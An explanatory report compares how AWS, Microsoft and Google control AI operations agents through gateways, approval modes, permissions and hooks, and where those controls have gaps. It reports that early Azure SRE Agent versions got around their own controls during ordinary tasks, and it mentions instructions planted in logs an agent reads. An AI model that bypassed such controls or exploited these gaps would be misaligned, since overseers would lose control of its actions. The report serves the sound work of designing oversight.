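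Greenlight begins by denying an agent every tool and network destination. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a team then sets rules for the agent's access. The team chooses which connections to allow and supplies material such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. A language model drafts rules from this material. Automated reasoning software, which works out what follows logically from a set of statements, then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a proposed rule, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Once people have approved the rules, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and blocks any that break them. The agent can't edit the rules because they sit outside its program.

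Take the rule that no agent may open the payment database to the internet. A tester would try the obvious command, see that the gateway blocks it, and perhaps try a few others. But an agent might get there in two steps, by making one firewall group public and then attaching the database to that group. Each call could be acceptable by itself. The reasoning software represents the permitted calls and their effects as logical statements, and searches for any sequence that is allowed and yet leaves the database open. If it can prove that there is none, the following holds:

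for every sequence of calls *s*: if the rules allow *s*, then *s* does not open the database to the internet

The proof is valuable because it covers all the represented scenarios at once, including those nobody thought to test. Wheatley is wrong to write that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other, because nobody can generalise safely from one scenario.

Before Greenlight, AWS already sold a gateway that enforces rules outside the agent, blocking every tool call unless a written policy allows it. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, thinks the advance is checking the rules themselves before they take effect. He also points out that Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and that it can find permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

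### What a proof doesn't cover

A proof is only as reliable as the description of the system it starts from, and Dickson gives several examples of this limit in CBINEWS. Greenlight assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some checks end without a result. The analysis also covers only the gateway that the customer names, and doesn't establish that the agent has no other way to reach the same tools. That last limit matters to operations teams because large companies often have old scripts and forgotten credentials that bypass the official gateway.

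Dickson says logic can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct. Many companies have never written their real policies down in full, and part of what an experienced engineer knows is when to make an exception. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the same report, contrasts a limit on refunds, which a company can state exactly, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. "Don't restart the payment service at a bad time" also needs interpretation until somebody defines a bad time. Garman seems to accept that defining such rules is hard work. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told the consultancies that install AWS products that customers "need your help".

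Greenlight can't check whether a diagnosis is correct either. When Claude proposed more servers for Anthropic's failed cache, the number was within any reasonable capacity limit, so a gateway would have allowed it. Garman's own arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the agent's errors break a rule and half are permitted but mistaken, and that the agent recovers from every blocked call. A perfect gateway then halves the error rate to 0.05%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 61%. That improvement is nowhere near enough to leave the agent alone with such a task.

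Greenlight would be most useful where the harm to avoid is easy to state, as in the firewall repair that AWS blocked in Takayama's test. With a proof that no permitted change can expose the database to the internet, an operator could reasonably let an agent restore an internal firewall rule without asking for approval. The agent might still pick the wrong rule and prolong the outage a little, but nobody outside the company could reach the database. Greenlight offers the hard limits that made people comfortable with autoscaling, but it doesn't supply a measurable target or make changes reversible.

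### Changes without approval

AWS describes no mode in which Ops Agent makes changes without approval. In December 2026 it was still promising customers that "nothing runs until you approve". But its leaders clearly want agents in general to have more autonomy. According to Mzekandaba, Garman defined trust in his keynote as being able to sign off on agents doing complex work autonomously, and said that a lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents into production. He was introducing a product meant to provide that trust, so this is partly a sales argument.

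AWS also expects Greenlight to need fewer human decisions over time, CBINEWS reports, because the service proposes better rules as it encounters new situations. People would approve those rules instead of individual actions, which amounts to setting limits and auditing what the agent does within them afterward. Because the proposals are based partly on records of the agent's past activity, a team that accepts them too readily could approve rules that permit whatever the agent habitually tries. Bellamkonda's remark that people who approve every action eventually miss things also applies to approving rules.

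If AWS decides to let Ops Agent act alone, it already has most of what it needs. The customer's role, the list of supported operations and the short-lived credentials would work the same way if a rule replaced the operator's approval. AWS would probably begin with operations that are easy to undo and keep the ban on deletion, which already applies even when a person approves the change.

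## Azure SRE Agent: customers choose between approving and letting it act

Microsoft already sells the kind of autonomy that AWS withholds. Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and customers decide for each kind of incident whether it must ask before changing anything. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for a person to approve it, which is L2 on Google's scale. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards, which is L3. In 2026, Microsoft made Autonomous the default for incident response, but it still advises customers to use Review for production systems.

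### One restart in each mode

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use on a production service. The agent, in Review mode, acknowledges the alert in PagerDuty, a service that pages on-call engineers. It then checks measurements, recent releases and its record of past incidents. Memory is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has released new code, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. The agent posts this evidence and proposes a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. Someone approves, the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%. Microsoft presents this as work the agent does "while you sleep", but someone has to be awake to approve the restart.

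In Autonomous mode, the agent acts without proposing the change first. Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives the example of a staging service, a copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The agent finds the service running slowly, restarts it, and reports that memory use is back to normal. A restart can take a service down for 30 to 60 seconds, which hardly matters for a test copy but may matter a lot for a payment service.

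The 3:47 restart probably doesn't fix the cause. Memory use that climbs for two hours without a new release suggests a slow leak, and this had happened before. If memory use was also about 42% at 1:30, it would be back at 94% shortly after 6 a.m. An engineer who has to approve the same restart twice in one night has good reason to look for the leak. In Autonomous mode, the agent could restart the service every couple of hours for weeks, recording a resolved incident each time, until somebody reads the record.

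### Permissions and refusals

Run modes only settle whether the agent asks. What it can reach depends on its managed identity, an account of its own in Azure. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels that customers can give this identity: Reader, which lets the agent look at resources, and Privileged, which also lets it change them. Reader is the default. For an action that changes something, Microsoft combines the two settings like this:

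| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the permission | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts |
| Agent lacks the permission | Asks for approval, then for a person's credentials | Asks for a person's credentials |

An Autonomous agent with only Reader permissions still has to wait for a person. When its command fails with an authorisation error, it shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of "Approve action". Whoever presses it lets the agent use their credentials. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses those credentials for every operation in the task, so pressing the button once can authorise much more than the command shown. By contrast, AWS's temporary credentials cover only the approved operation.

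With the right permissions, the agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool. It never runs delete or remove commands, and sends people to the Azure portal for those. It also refuses all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, and won't modify a resource locked as read-only. Microsoft lists granting someone a role as an example of what the agent can do, but the agent's identity would need permission to assign roles, which ordinary Contributor access doesn't include.

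AWS, by contrast, starts from a list of supported operations, which did not include adding a firewall rule when Takayama tested Ops Agent. Microsoft's agent can make that kind of repair. In a Microsoft demonstration, the engineer had three ways to restore a web application's access to its database. The quickest opened the database to connections from any Azure service, and the slowest set up a private connection. The engineer approved the quickest, which the demonstration rated as only moderately secure and suited to non-production systems. Approval was useful here because a person saw the alternatives and chose between speed and security, a choice an Autonomous agent would have to make alone.

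### Who may approve

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action or let the agent use their credentials. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends this role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders, and the more limited Standard User role for first responders. The engineer on call may therefore be able to request a restart but not approve it. A company that follows this advice also needs an Administrator on call, or it will lose the time saved on diagnosis while looking for one.

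A third role, Author, can't approve the agent's actions but can write response plans, the settings that tell the agent which incidents to take and how to deal with them. Each plan has its own run mode, so an Author can apparently write one that lets the agent restart services without approval. In late 2025, Microsoft gave one role, Admin, the power both to approve actions and to write response plans.

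Scheduled tasks are jobs that the agent runs at set times. A Standard User who creates one through Azure's API can't give it more autonomy than the agent's general setting allows. Microsoft describes no such limit on Authors' response plans.

### Actions the button doesn't cover

The Approve button appears only for operations on Azure infrastructure. In Review mode the agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the customer's response plan. It is strange to require approval for a restart but not for an email, since a mistaken email telling customers that their data is lost can do more lasting harm than a needless restart.

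Customers can extend control to these actions with rules on individual tools. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* gives the order in which the agent applies them:

1. A "deny" rule blocks the tool.
2. Otherwise, an "allow" rule runs it immediately, even in Review mode.
3. Otherwise, an "ask" rule pauses for approval in Review mode, but approves automatically in Autonomous mode.

If a customer runs the agent in Autonomous mode and adds an "ask" rule for emails, the agent won't ask about emails, even though the customer will reasonably expect it to.

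"Allow" rules have a similar problem. Any user can add one for a single conversation, and Microsoft suggests doing so as a temporary override for an on-call engineer. As documented, a Standard User could therefore waive approval for a command that only an Administrator may approve. An Administrator can prevent this with a "deny" rule, but by itself that rule would also block the command when an Administrator wanted it run.

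A hook, a check that runs before or after a tool call, takes priority over all these rules. An Administrator can use one to make the agent ask for approval even in Autonomous mode or when a user has added an "allow" rule. A hook can be a short script or a question to a language model, but only a script can make the agent pause for a person. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that if a hook crashes, the tool call goes ahead unless the customer has chosen otherwise, so a broken script removes the protection without anyone noticing. It also warns that a list of forbidden commands catches only the spellings its writer thought of, and that a hook that runs after a tool call can hide the result from the agent but can't undo the command. Microsoft nevertheless used an after-the-call hook as the "safety guardrail" in a demonstration of a database restart.

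### How the defaults changed

Autonomous mode has existed since the first preview, but Microsoft used to emphasize approval far more. Microsoft's mid-2025 guide, *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*, stated that any action on a customer's behalf required the customer's approval, but also listed a mode that required none. When Microsoft opened the preview to everyone that October, Jain (2025) wrote in *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval". This promise applied only to the default, since customers could already choose full automation. Successive versions of Microsoft's documentation show that the default changed between March and June 2026.

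| Setting | March 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response plans | Review | Autonomous |
| Scheduled tasks | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The agent as a whole | Review, as an upper limit | Review, as a fallback |

The change in the bottom row matters as much as the one in the top row. In March, no plan or task could act without approval while the agent as a whole was in Review mode, so a customer had to raise the agent-wide setting first. Since June, that setting has applied only where a plan or task has no mode of its own.

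This is why Microsoft can describe both Review and Autonomous as the default. If a customer leaves a new agent in Review, then writes a response plan for production alerts and accepts the form's default settings, that plan runs in Autonomous mode. The agent's settings still show Review. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. To follow that advice, the customer has to switch every production plan to Review.

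Customers who accept every default are still protected from unapproved changes, because the agent starts with Reader permissions and has to ask for credentials. Those who chose Privileged, perhaps so that approved repairs would run without delay, don't have this protection. Microsoft gives no reason for the new default, though it may have assumed that people who write plans for unattended incidents want an unattended response. With production systems at stake, it would be safer to make them choose.

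### Watching for two to four weeks

Microsoft advises new customers to start in Review, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous wherever they always approve. This is a sensible start, and Google's developers similarly ran Autopilot in simulation before letting it set real limits. But a few weeks may not produce much evidence. If an alert goes off five times in a month and the engineer correctly approves all five repairs, the agent could still be wrong 45% of the time, because an agent with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all five right (0.55⁵). Ruling out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 correct repairs in a row. An unbroken run of approvals may also mean that the engineer has stopped reading the proposals.

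Another difficulty is that customers approve the agent's individual actions but automate its response to a trigger. An engineer may have approved twenty restarts for high memory. When she switches that response plan to Autonomous, she permits whatever the agent decides to do about high memory, within its permissions. Microsoft advertises this flexibility as an advantage over scripts, because the same symptom might lead to a restart one day and to added capacity the next. The twenty restarts are poor evidence of whether the agent will add capacity appropriately. She could solve this by giving the agent's identity a custom role that allows only restarts, which would make the agent much more like an autoscaler, whose actions are narrow and approved in advance.

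### Microsoft's internal figures

Microsoft uses the agent on its own services and has published three counts of the incidents involved.

| Date | Incidents | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 35,000 | "mitigated" |
| April 2026 | Over 35,000 | "handled autonomously", in nine months |
| August 2026 | Over 1.5 million | "processed", with "up to 50%" resolved without people |

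The March figure accompanied the product's general release. Microsoft had 1,300 agents running internally, so 35,000 incidents is about 27 per agent. "Mitigated" should mean that the harm stopped, but it doesn't show who approved the repair. A month later, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) gave the same number for incidents "handled autonomously". That wording suggests more autonomy, but "handled" may not mean that the harm stopped, since an agent can handle an incident by investigating it and passing it to an engineer. AbdulAziz also writes that everything happens within "human approval checks". Neither figure comes with the total number of incidents at Microsoft, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

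Microsoft's August announcement, *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), gives a total 43 times April's figure. The agent by then covered more than 3,000 services, and some of the increase must be real growth. But a 43-fold rise in under five months more likely means that Microsoft had begun counting something broader, such as every alert the agent read. "Up to 50%" is a maximum, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it refers to the best team, the best month or one type of incident. The agent resolved at most 750,000 incidents without people, and the true number could be far lower.

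An agent can also resolve an incident without repairing anything. Every agent, even one with Reader permissions, can acknowledge and close alerts in Azure's monitoring system. If half of the 1.5 million were duplicates, false alarms or brief faults that cleared by themselves, agents could have closed those without changing a server. That would be useful, because engineers lose a lot of sleep to such alerts, but it would be weak evidence of how fast operators are giving up approval of repairs.

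Some evidence supports this reading. Mehta (2026), who manages engineers at Microsoft, described the company's current rule for this agent in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, published four days before the August announcement. In production, the agent can read freely but must wait for human approval before every change, and it can't delete anything. If the rule held everywhere, none of the incidents resolved without people could have involved a change to production. Some teams may have had exceptions, though, because Mehta also describes a newer, unfinished system that lets low-risk actions through.

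The figures for time saved are also uncertain. In November, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) put the total so far at over 20,000 engineering hours. In March, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) gave 20,000 hours "every month", but Microsoft later removed those two words. AbdulAziz's April figure was 50,000 hours over nine months, or about 5,600 a month, so the correction was probably right.

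AbdulAziz claims that the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts customers' web applications, cut its time to mitigation from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes. The two figures probably don't cover the same kinds of incident. On-call engineers don't normally leave a serious outage running for 40 hours, so the human average probably includes minor problems that waited in a queue, and a few of those are enough to distort it. If people mitigate 90 incidents in an hour each and another ten in 396 hours each, the average is 40.5 hours, even though the typical incident took one. AbdulAziz doesn't say how many incidents the 3 minutes cover, or whether the agent took only the simpler ones.

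Google gives its engineers five minutes just to start working on an urgent alert, so a team that routinely mitigates incidents in three minutes can't be waiting for someone to wake up, find a laptop and read a proposal. Either the agent was acting alone in these cases, contrary to Mehta's rule, or an approver was already at the keyboard.

### Restricting the environment

Mehta thinks that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, because the person is still running the system "one click at a time". An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident. Approving only its overall plan does not work either, since the agent can change the plan between any two calls. Mehta therefore assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in a log it reads, and asks what its environment would let it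 do.

Microsoft came to this view after early versions of the agent got around their controls while trying to complete ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. The controls ran on the same machine as the agent, where it could read and bypass them. Microsoft has since moved them into four layers outside the agent's reach.

The agent now runs the code it writes in a small virtual machine, separate from the software that enforces policy. By default, this machine can't send data to outside addresses. The agent's login credentials are also kept out of the machine. When a tool needs to log in, it gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the machine swaps this for a real credential that works once, for one operation at one destination. Passwords and keys can still get in when a tool returns them as data, for example in a log or a configuration file. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that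 removes them before they reach the agent's model.

These two layers limit where a mistake can spread, but Mehta recognises that an authorised action can still be wrong. The third layer, a separate guard, is meant to catch such actions. It scores each proposed action on the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Restarting a test server that has clearly stopped responding would go ahead. The same restart on a critical production system, or after a safety check had failed to return a result, would wait for a person. The fourth layer limits the agent's tools, memory and credentials to what the role of the person instructing it allows, so that a junior user can't use the agent's greater access.

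The third layer would replace human approval, but Mehta calls it the least settled part of the design. It should catch an agent that acts on missing or outdated evidence, but it could still allow a low-risk action if the agent had misread current evidence, as Claude did with Anthropic's failed cache.

Customers don't get all of this by default. Microsoft says each agent gets its own virtual machine, but it also lists "Unrestricted" as the default for outbound network access, a setting it recommends only for short-term test systems without sensitive data. The conversation-level "allow" rules also conflict with the fourth layer, because they let a user who lacks the authority to approve a change have the agent make it anyway.

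### Ignite 2026: other clouds and an identity of its own

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft introduced connectors, in public preview, that let the agent investigate systems in AWS and Google Cloud as well as Azure. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud* (2026) gives the example of an inventory program that runs in Azure but reads from a database in AWS. When the program starts returning errors, the agent can check the program's logs in Azure and then the database's metrics in AWS, which an engineer would otherwise do in two separate consoles.

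The connectors also complicate approval, because the Approve button in Review mode is for Azure infrastructure. For other clouds, customers rely on tool rules and on the permissions they grant in each cloud. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and switching one to write access doesn't by itself give the agent new permissions in Google Cloud. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog collection explains that all of a customer's AWS connections share one set of tool approvals. A company with separate AWS accounts for testing and production therefore can't make approvals stricter in one than in the other, and has to set different permissions in the accounts themselves. If it lets Microsoft's agent make changes in AWS, it could end up with two agents in one account, and only Amazon's always asks for approval.

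Microsoft also gave the agent an identity in Entra, the company's system for managing employees' accounts, and made it a group member in Teams. The agent already had a managed identity for reaching Azure resources. According to Microsoft, an Entra agent identity adds a human sponsor, policy checks on tool calls and a log of what the agent does. A named sponsor should help with later audits, since somebody is responsible for reading the log. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) describes a related preview in which agents from different teams work together. Having a sponsor doesn't settle who approves a repair that one team's agent requests from another's.

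The most cautious of the Ignite additions lets developers who have no agent of their own start a short debugging session from an application's page in Azure Container Apps. The agent uses the developer's identity, proposes fixes but can't make them, and asks permission even to read the logs. Microsoft deletes the session's virtual machine when the developer is done.

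## Google's AI Operator and Gemini Cloud Assist: what Google lets agents do inside and what it sells

Google lets an agent repair some of its own production systems without human approval, but the agents it sells to cloud customers must get approval before they change anything. Microsoft, by contrast, lets customers allow Azure SRE Agent to act alone in production, while the internal rule that Mehta described required a person to approve every production change.

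Google's public position shifted during 2026. In January, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas described their command-line tool as a copilot, "not an autopilot", and expected the engineer's confirmation step to change as confidence in the agents grew. In May, Papapanagiotou and colleagues described AI Operator, which already makes some repairs by itself. The two tools are separate, so AI Operator may have been doing this in January too. Google expects AI coding tools to quadruple the pace of software development, and it is automating operations partly to keep their cost from rising with it.

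### From alert to mitigation

A read-only system called AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to collect information about recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, which it attaches to the alert with links to the original data. Both the on-call engineer and AI Operator can use this material.

AI Operator is meant to be the first responder. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how Google's experts investigated similar incidents. For the payment bug, one investigation might look at recent releases while another checks memory use and a third checks the services that payments depend on. If memory use began to climb right after the evening's release, a rollback would be the likely fix. The agent can also use playbooks and written instructions for particular mitigations, and it can start further agents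 for deeper analysis.

Google Cloud advises human teams to roll back first and investigate afterwards. AI Operator looks for the cause first, which adds little delay if the investigation takes only minutes. If it can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts everything it has found to Google's incident platform.

When AI Operator does find a cause, it picks a mitigation. A person must accept the mitigation for "critical operations" (L2), while the agent acts alone in "minor incidents" (L3). Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define either term. Because the first describes an action and the second describes an incident, it is unclear which level applies when a small fault needs a drastic repair or a serious outage needs only one restart. However, a separate program checks each action and can require approval.

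After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. Otherwise it investigates again and tries another mitigation. Under Google's definitions, trying a second mitigation is part of L4, while at L3 a person should take over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether the agent undoes a failed repair before starting the next one. If it doesn't, two partly effective changes can make a fault much harder to understand.

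A cleared alert is fairly weak evidence that the problem is gone, since even restarting the payment service would clear it for a while. Engineers can follow the agent's reasoning on a central screen and comment on any step, but probably nobody is watching during a minor incident at 2 a.m.

### The safety gateway

AI Operator can change production only by sending a request to a gateway, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call either Actus or the Actuation Agent. The second name is a little misleading, because they describe the gateway's safety rules as deterministic. They say the same rules apply whether a person or an agent makes the request.

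Actus gives the agent a list of available mitigations, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent chooses one, and Actus fills in the details to make an exact plan. It then runs these checks:

1. A dry run predicts what the action would do and how much of the system it would affect, without changing anything. Google requires every tool that agents use to support this.
2. The action must be aimed at an incident that is still open.
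3. No other action under way may conflict with it.
4. A risk score takes account of current conditions, which can include releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's allowed downtime remains.

If the score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. In Azure SRE Agent, the customer sets the run mode for a whole response plan, and it stays the same regardless of load. Mehta's unfinished guard at Microsoft would work more like Actus.

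A restart of the wrong service could pass all four checks, since none of them tests the diagnosis. AI Insights, a system that labels past incidents with categories of risk, might help a little, because agents can consult it before they choose a repair. Malesevic and Heiser describe it in a companion article.

Once an action starts, Actus keeps checking whether it has succeeded. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 authority everywhere at once. This could matter a lot in a large outage, when many agents might respond to symptoms of the same fault. Slack's engineers needed something like it in 2021, when their autoscaler was removing servers they still needed. But pausing could leave a rollback finished on only half the machines.

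Google also requires backup plans, automated or manual, in case the AI fails. The manual option is hard to reconcile with Google's view that engineers' manual repair skills aren't worth preserving artificially, because it depends on people who can still make those repairs.

### Draining a site on a quiet night and at a regional peak

Papapanagiotou and colleagues give traffic draining as an example of an action whose risk depends on when it is taken. When a site is drained, the load balancer stops sending users there and the remaining sites take over its traffic. Suppose a region has five equal sites, each able to handle 100 units of traffic, and one of them starts returning errors.

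| | Total traffic | Load per site now | After draining one | After draining two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 160 | 32% | 40% | 53% |
| Ordinary evening | 320 | 64% | 80% | 107% |
| Regional peak | 380 | 76% | 95% | 127% |

On the quiet night, AI Operator requests to drain the faulty site at L3. The dry run predicts 40% load on the other sites, the incident is open, and no other drain is under way. Actus allows the request and users stop seeing errors. The on-call engineer can read about it in the morning.

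The check for conflicting actions is necessary because each dry run evaluates only one change. If two agents each ask to drain a different site on the ordinary evening, each dry run predicts a safe 80% load, but the two drains together would push the remaining three sites past their limit. Actus can catch this only if it sees both requests, which is a good reason to send all changes through a single gateway.

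At the regional peak, draining one site would leave the other four at 95% of capacity, where a small surge could overload them all. Actus would probably downgrade the request to L2 (Google doesn't publish the threshold), and the engineer would have to decide whether to drain the site. The faulty site handles a fifth of the region's traffic, so if it fails 5% of its requests, only 1% of the region's requests are failing. She might reasonably leave it running and look for a repair that doesn't put the rest of the region at risk.

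So the engineer gets the hard cases at the busiest times. This seems like the right division of work, but it means Google gives up the speed of autonomous repair when an outage affects the most people.

### How an agent earns a higher level

New agents at Google start at L2. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say an agent moves up only for specific kinds of incident, and only after sustained and statistically significant success against records that human experts have verified.

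The records come from a system called IRM-Analyzer, which reads the chat messages, notes and commands from an incident and reconstructs what the engineers did and in what order. Google sorts the records into three tiers by quality. Simple rules produce the Bronze records, a program produces the Silver ones, and people verify the Gold ones. Google calibrates the Silver records against the Gold.

This sorting matters because bad records distort the agent's score. Suppose the agent picks the right mitigation in 95% of incidents, but 10% of the records are wrong. If the errors are unrelated and a wrong record never happens to match the agent's answer, the agent will score only 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). A sample of Gold records reveals the 10% error rate, so the score can be corrected. Bad records are more dangerous when they inflate the score. If the labelling program and the agent both tend to attribute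 incidents to the latest release, their shared mistakes will count as correct answers.

Google collects Gold records during engineers' normal work. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests a description of the repair, which she accepts, corrects or rejects. This saves a lot of tedious labelling. But a tired engineer may accept a description that is only nearly right, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues themselves expect reviewers to approve code without properly checking it when AI produces more than they can read.

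Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and the choice of tools. An ordinary program grades the final answer, which must match the record exactly. For the payment bug, "roll back" would count as wrong because the agent would have to name the payment program and the exact version.

Google reports the final answers as precision and recall:

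precision = correct mitigations ÷ mitigations the agent proposed

recall = correct mitigations ÷ incidents that needed one

An agent that proposes a repair in 40 of 100 such incidents, and gets 38 right, has 95% precision and 38% recall. It could be a good candidate for L3, because the repairs it proposes are usually right and it leaves the other 60 incidents to people.

Exact matching is a strict test that can underrate an agent, because the engineer's recorded action may not be the only one that would have worked. If she drained a site and the agent would have rolled back a release, the agent scores zero even if the rollback would have ended the outage sooner. When deciding how much autonomy to allow, it is better to underrate an agent than to overrate it.

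Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct repairs in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). Google is large enough that it can probably collect that many for a common type of incident, while an Azure customer with five such alerts a month would need five years.

The method may get harder to use as AI Operator handles more types of incidents alone. Engineers then stop producing new examples of how to repair those incidents, while Google's systems keep changing. Google samples incidents for people to review, but the reviewers would be judging the agent's repair rather than recording an independent one.

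Faster coding may also rule out the easiest repair, which is rolling back to an older version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, a rollback can remove security patches and bug fixes along with the fault. They want engineers to be able to switch off individual features instead, and AI to write and deploy small patches during an incident. Testing for an exact match works for a feature switch but not for a patch, since two different patches can both be correct. Google would need another test before it let an agent deploy patches alone.

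### Google's results

Google's best-supported figure, also its most modest, is a 10% reduction in mean time to mitigation (MTTM) from a tool called Incident Hypothesis. The tool reads monitoring data, logs, playbooks and past incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. The figure comes from an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without the tool. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or a margin of error, but the design is much sounder than AWS's comparisons with an estimate of how long people would have taken. The tool only supplies information, so a person still approved and made every repair in the test.

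The larger figure, a reduction of about 44%, comes from Investigation Dashboards, pages that Google's software builds for each incident to show the evidence most likely to matter. Product teams have written over a hundred "troubleshooters" for them, each checking for symptoms in one area. Engineers can also start some repairs from the page, so part of the reduction may come from quicker action rather than quicker diagnosis.

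The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", and Google doesn't say how it made the comparison. Teams are likely to write troubleshooters for faults they already know well, which are easier to fix. If a quarter of incidents were supported and would otherwise take as long as the rest, the average time across all incidents would fall by 11%, about the same as in the A/B test. The two percentages therefore don't show that dashboards work four times as well as suggested causes.

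Google also reports that automatic anomaly detection raised the number of findings by 195%, but this doesn't mean nearly three times as many causes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat spotting an anomaly as the most basic of four abilities and identifying the root cause as the hardest.

None of these figures measures AI Operator. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has run "across thousands of incidents", but that presumably includes incidents where it only investigated or waited for approval. They show one incident that it diagnosed correctly and one that it got wrong. After the second, a language model criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. They don't publish how often it acts alone, how often those actions are wrong, how much harm the wrong ones do, or how often Actus sends a request back to a person.

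Google stores a record of every run, so it could probably calculate most of this. Before copying the design, another company would most want to know the error rate of actions the agent takes on its own. Without that rate, the paper is good evidence of how Google limits an agent but little evidence of how well the agent performs within those limits.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

Google Cloud's customers get a different product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers questions, designs systems and investigates faults. In April, Bachman and Envid (2026) announced in *Gemini Cloud Assist* that the product could start investigating when an alert goes off. It groups related alerts, tests several explanations in parallel, and can trace a fault from the infrastructure to the application's code. If the fault is in Google's own cloud, the customer can pass the whole investigation to Google's support staff.

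This is close to the first half of AI Operator's work, but the second half is missing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* state that these background investigations make no changes to the customer's systems, so they work at L1. In April they were available only in a private preview for customers who pay for Premium Support. Google Cloud's *Configure administrator settings* states that they are off by default and an administrator has to turn them on.

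The background agent has its own identity. Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode* describes its access as read-only, covering measurements, logs and the list of the customer's resources. The agent can't read databases or storage unless an administrator allows it. Each finding links to the alert or log entry behind it, which helps an engineer check the diagnosis before acting on it.

Gemini Cloud Assist can change cloud resources when a user asks it to in chat, but the user must explicitly consent to each change. According to Google Cloud, the assistant uses the user's permissions in this mode, and the log records its actions as if the user had taken them. Google's internal agents act under their own identities. A customer who uses the log to investigate a bad change may not be able to tell whether an engineer typed the command or approved one that Gemini wrote. If the customer hasn't turned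 on the relevant type of log, there may be no entry at all.

Other programs can also reach the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool for making changes, which accepts only two operations: applying a full description of a Kubernetes resource and altering part of an existing one.

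Either of the two operations can make major changes. An altered description can install a new version of a program or cut its copies from five to zero, which takes the service offline without deleting it. One option overrides other software that controls the same setting, so if an agent used it to fix the number of copies while an autoscaler was also managing them, the two could keep undoing each other's changes. Google labels the tool as potentially destructive, which warns the program that calls it but doesn't stop the call. *Gemini Cloud Assist*, a setup guide, also lists deletion among the tool's abilities, but says the tool works only where "Agent Actions" are enabled.

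There is little evidence so far that customers benefit. An engineer at Petco, a pet-supply retailer, told Google that the assistant had reduced how often he had to deal with developers' questions about Google Cloud by 60%, but that has little to do with outages. Google Cloud warns customers to double-check the assistant's proposals for reducing a sudden rise in costs.

Google gives no reason for keeping its customers at a lower level than itself, but its conditions for L3 suggest one. Actus has data on each site's spare capacity, all its tools support dry runs, and the nightly tests use Google's own incidents. Google can't assume any of this about a customer, who may have only one site and no record of past repairs. Microsoft faces the same problem and leaves the customer to judge when the agent is ready.

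### The database agents

Google's newest operations agents look after databases and follow the same rule. The Database Observability Agent investigates slow queries and overloaded databases. Shivprasad and Mehta wrote in *Introducing Database Operations Agents* (August 2026) that it can carry out "validated actions with your approval", a feature then in preview with select customers. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Launches AI-powered Agents to Simplify Database Lifecycle Management* also reported that the agent makes repairs once engineers approve them, which is L2.

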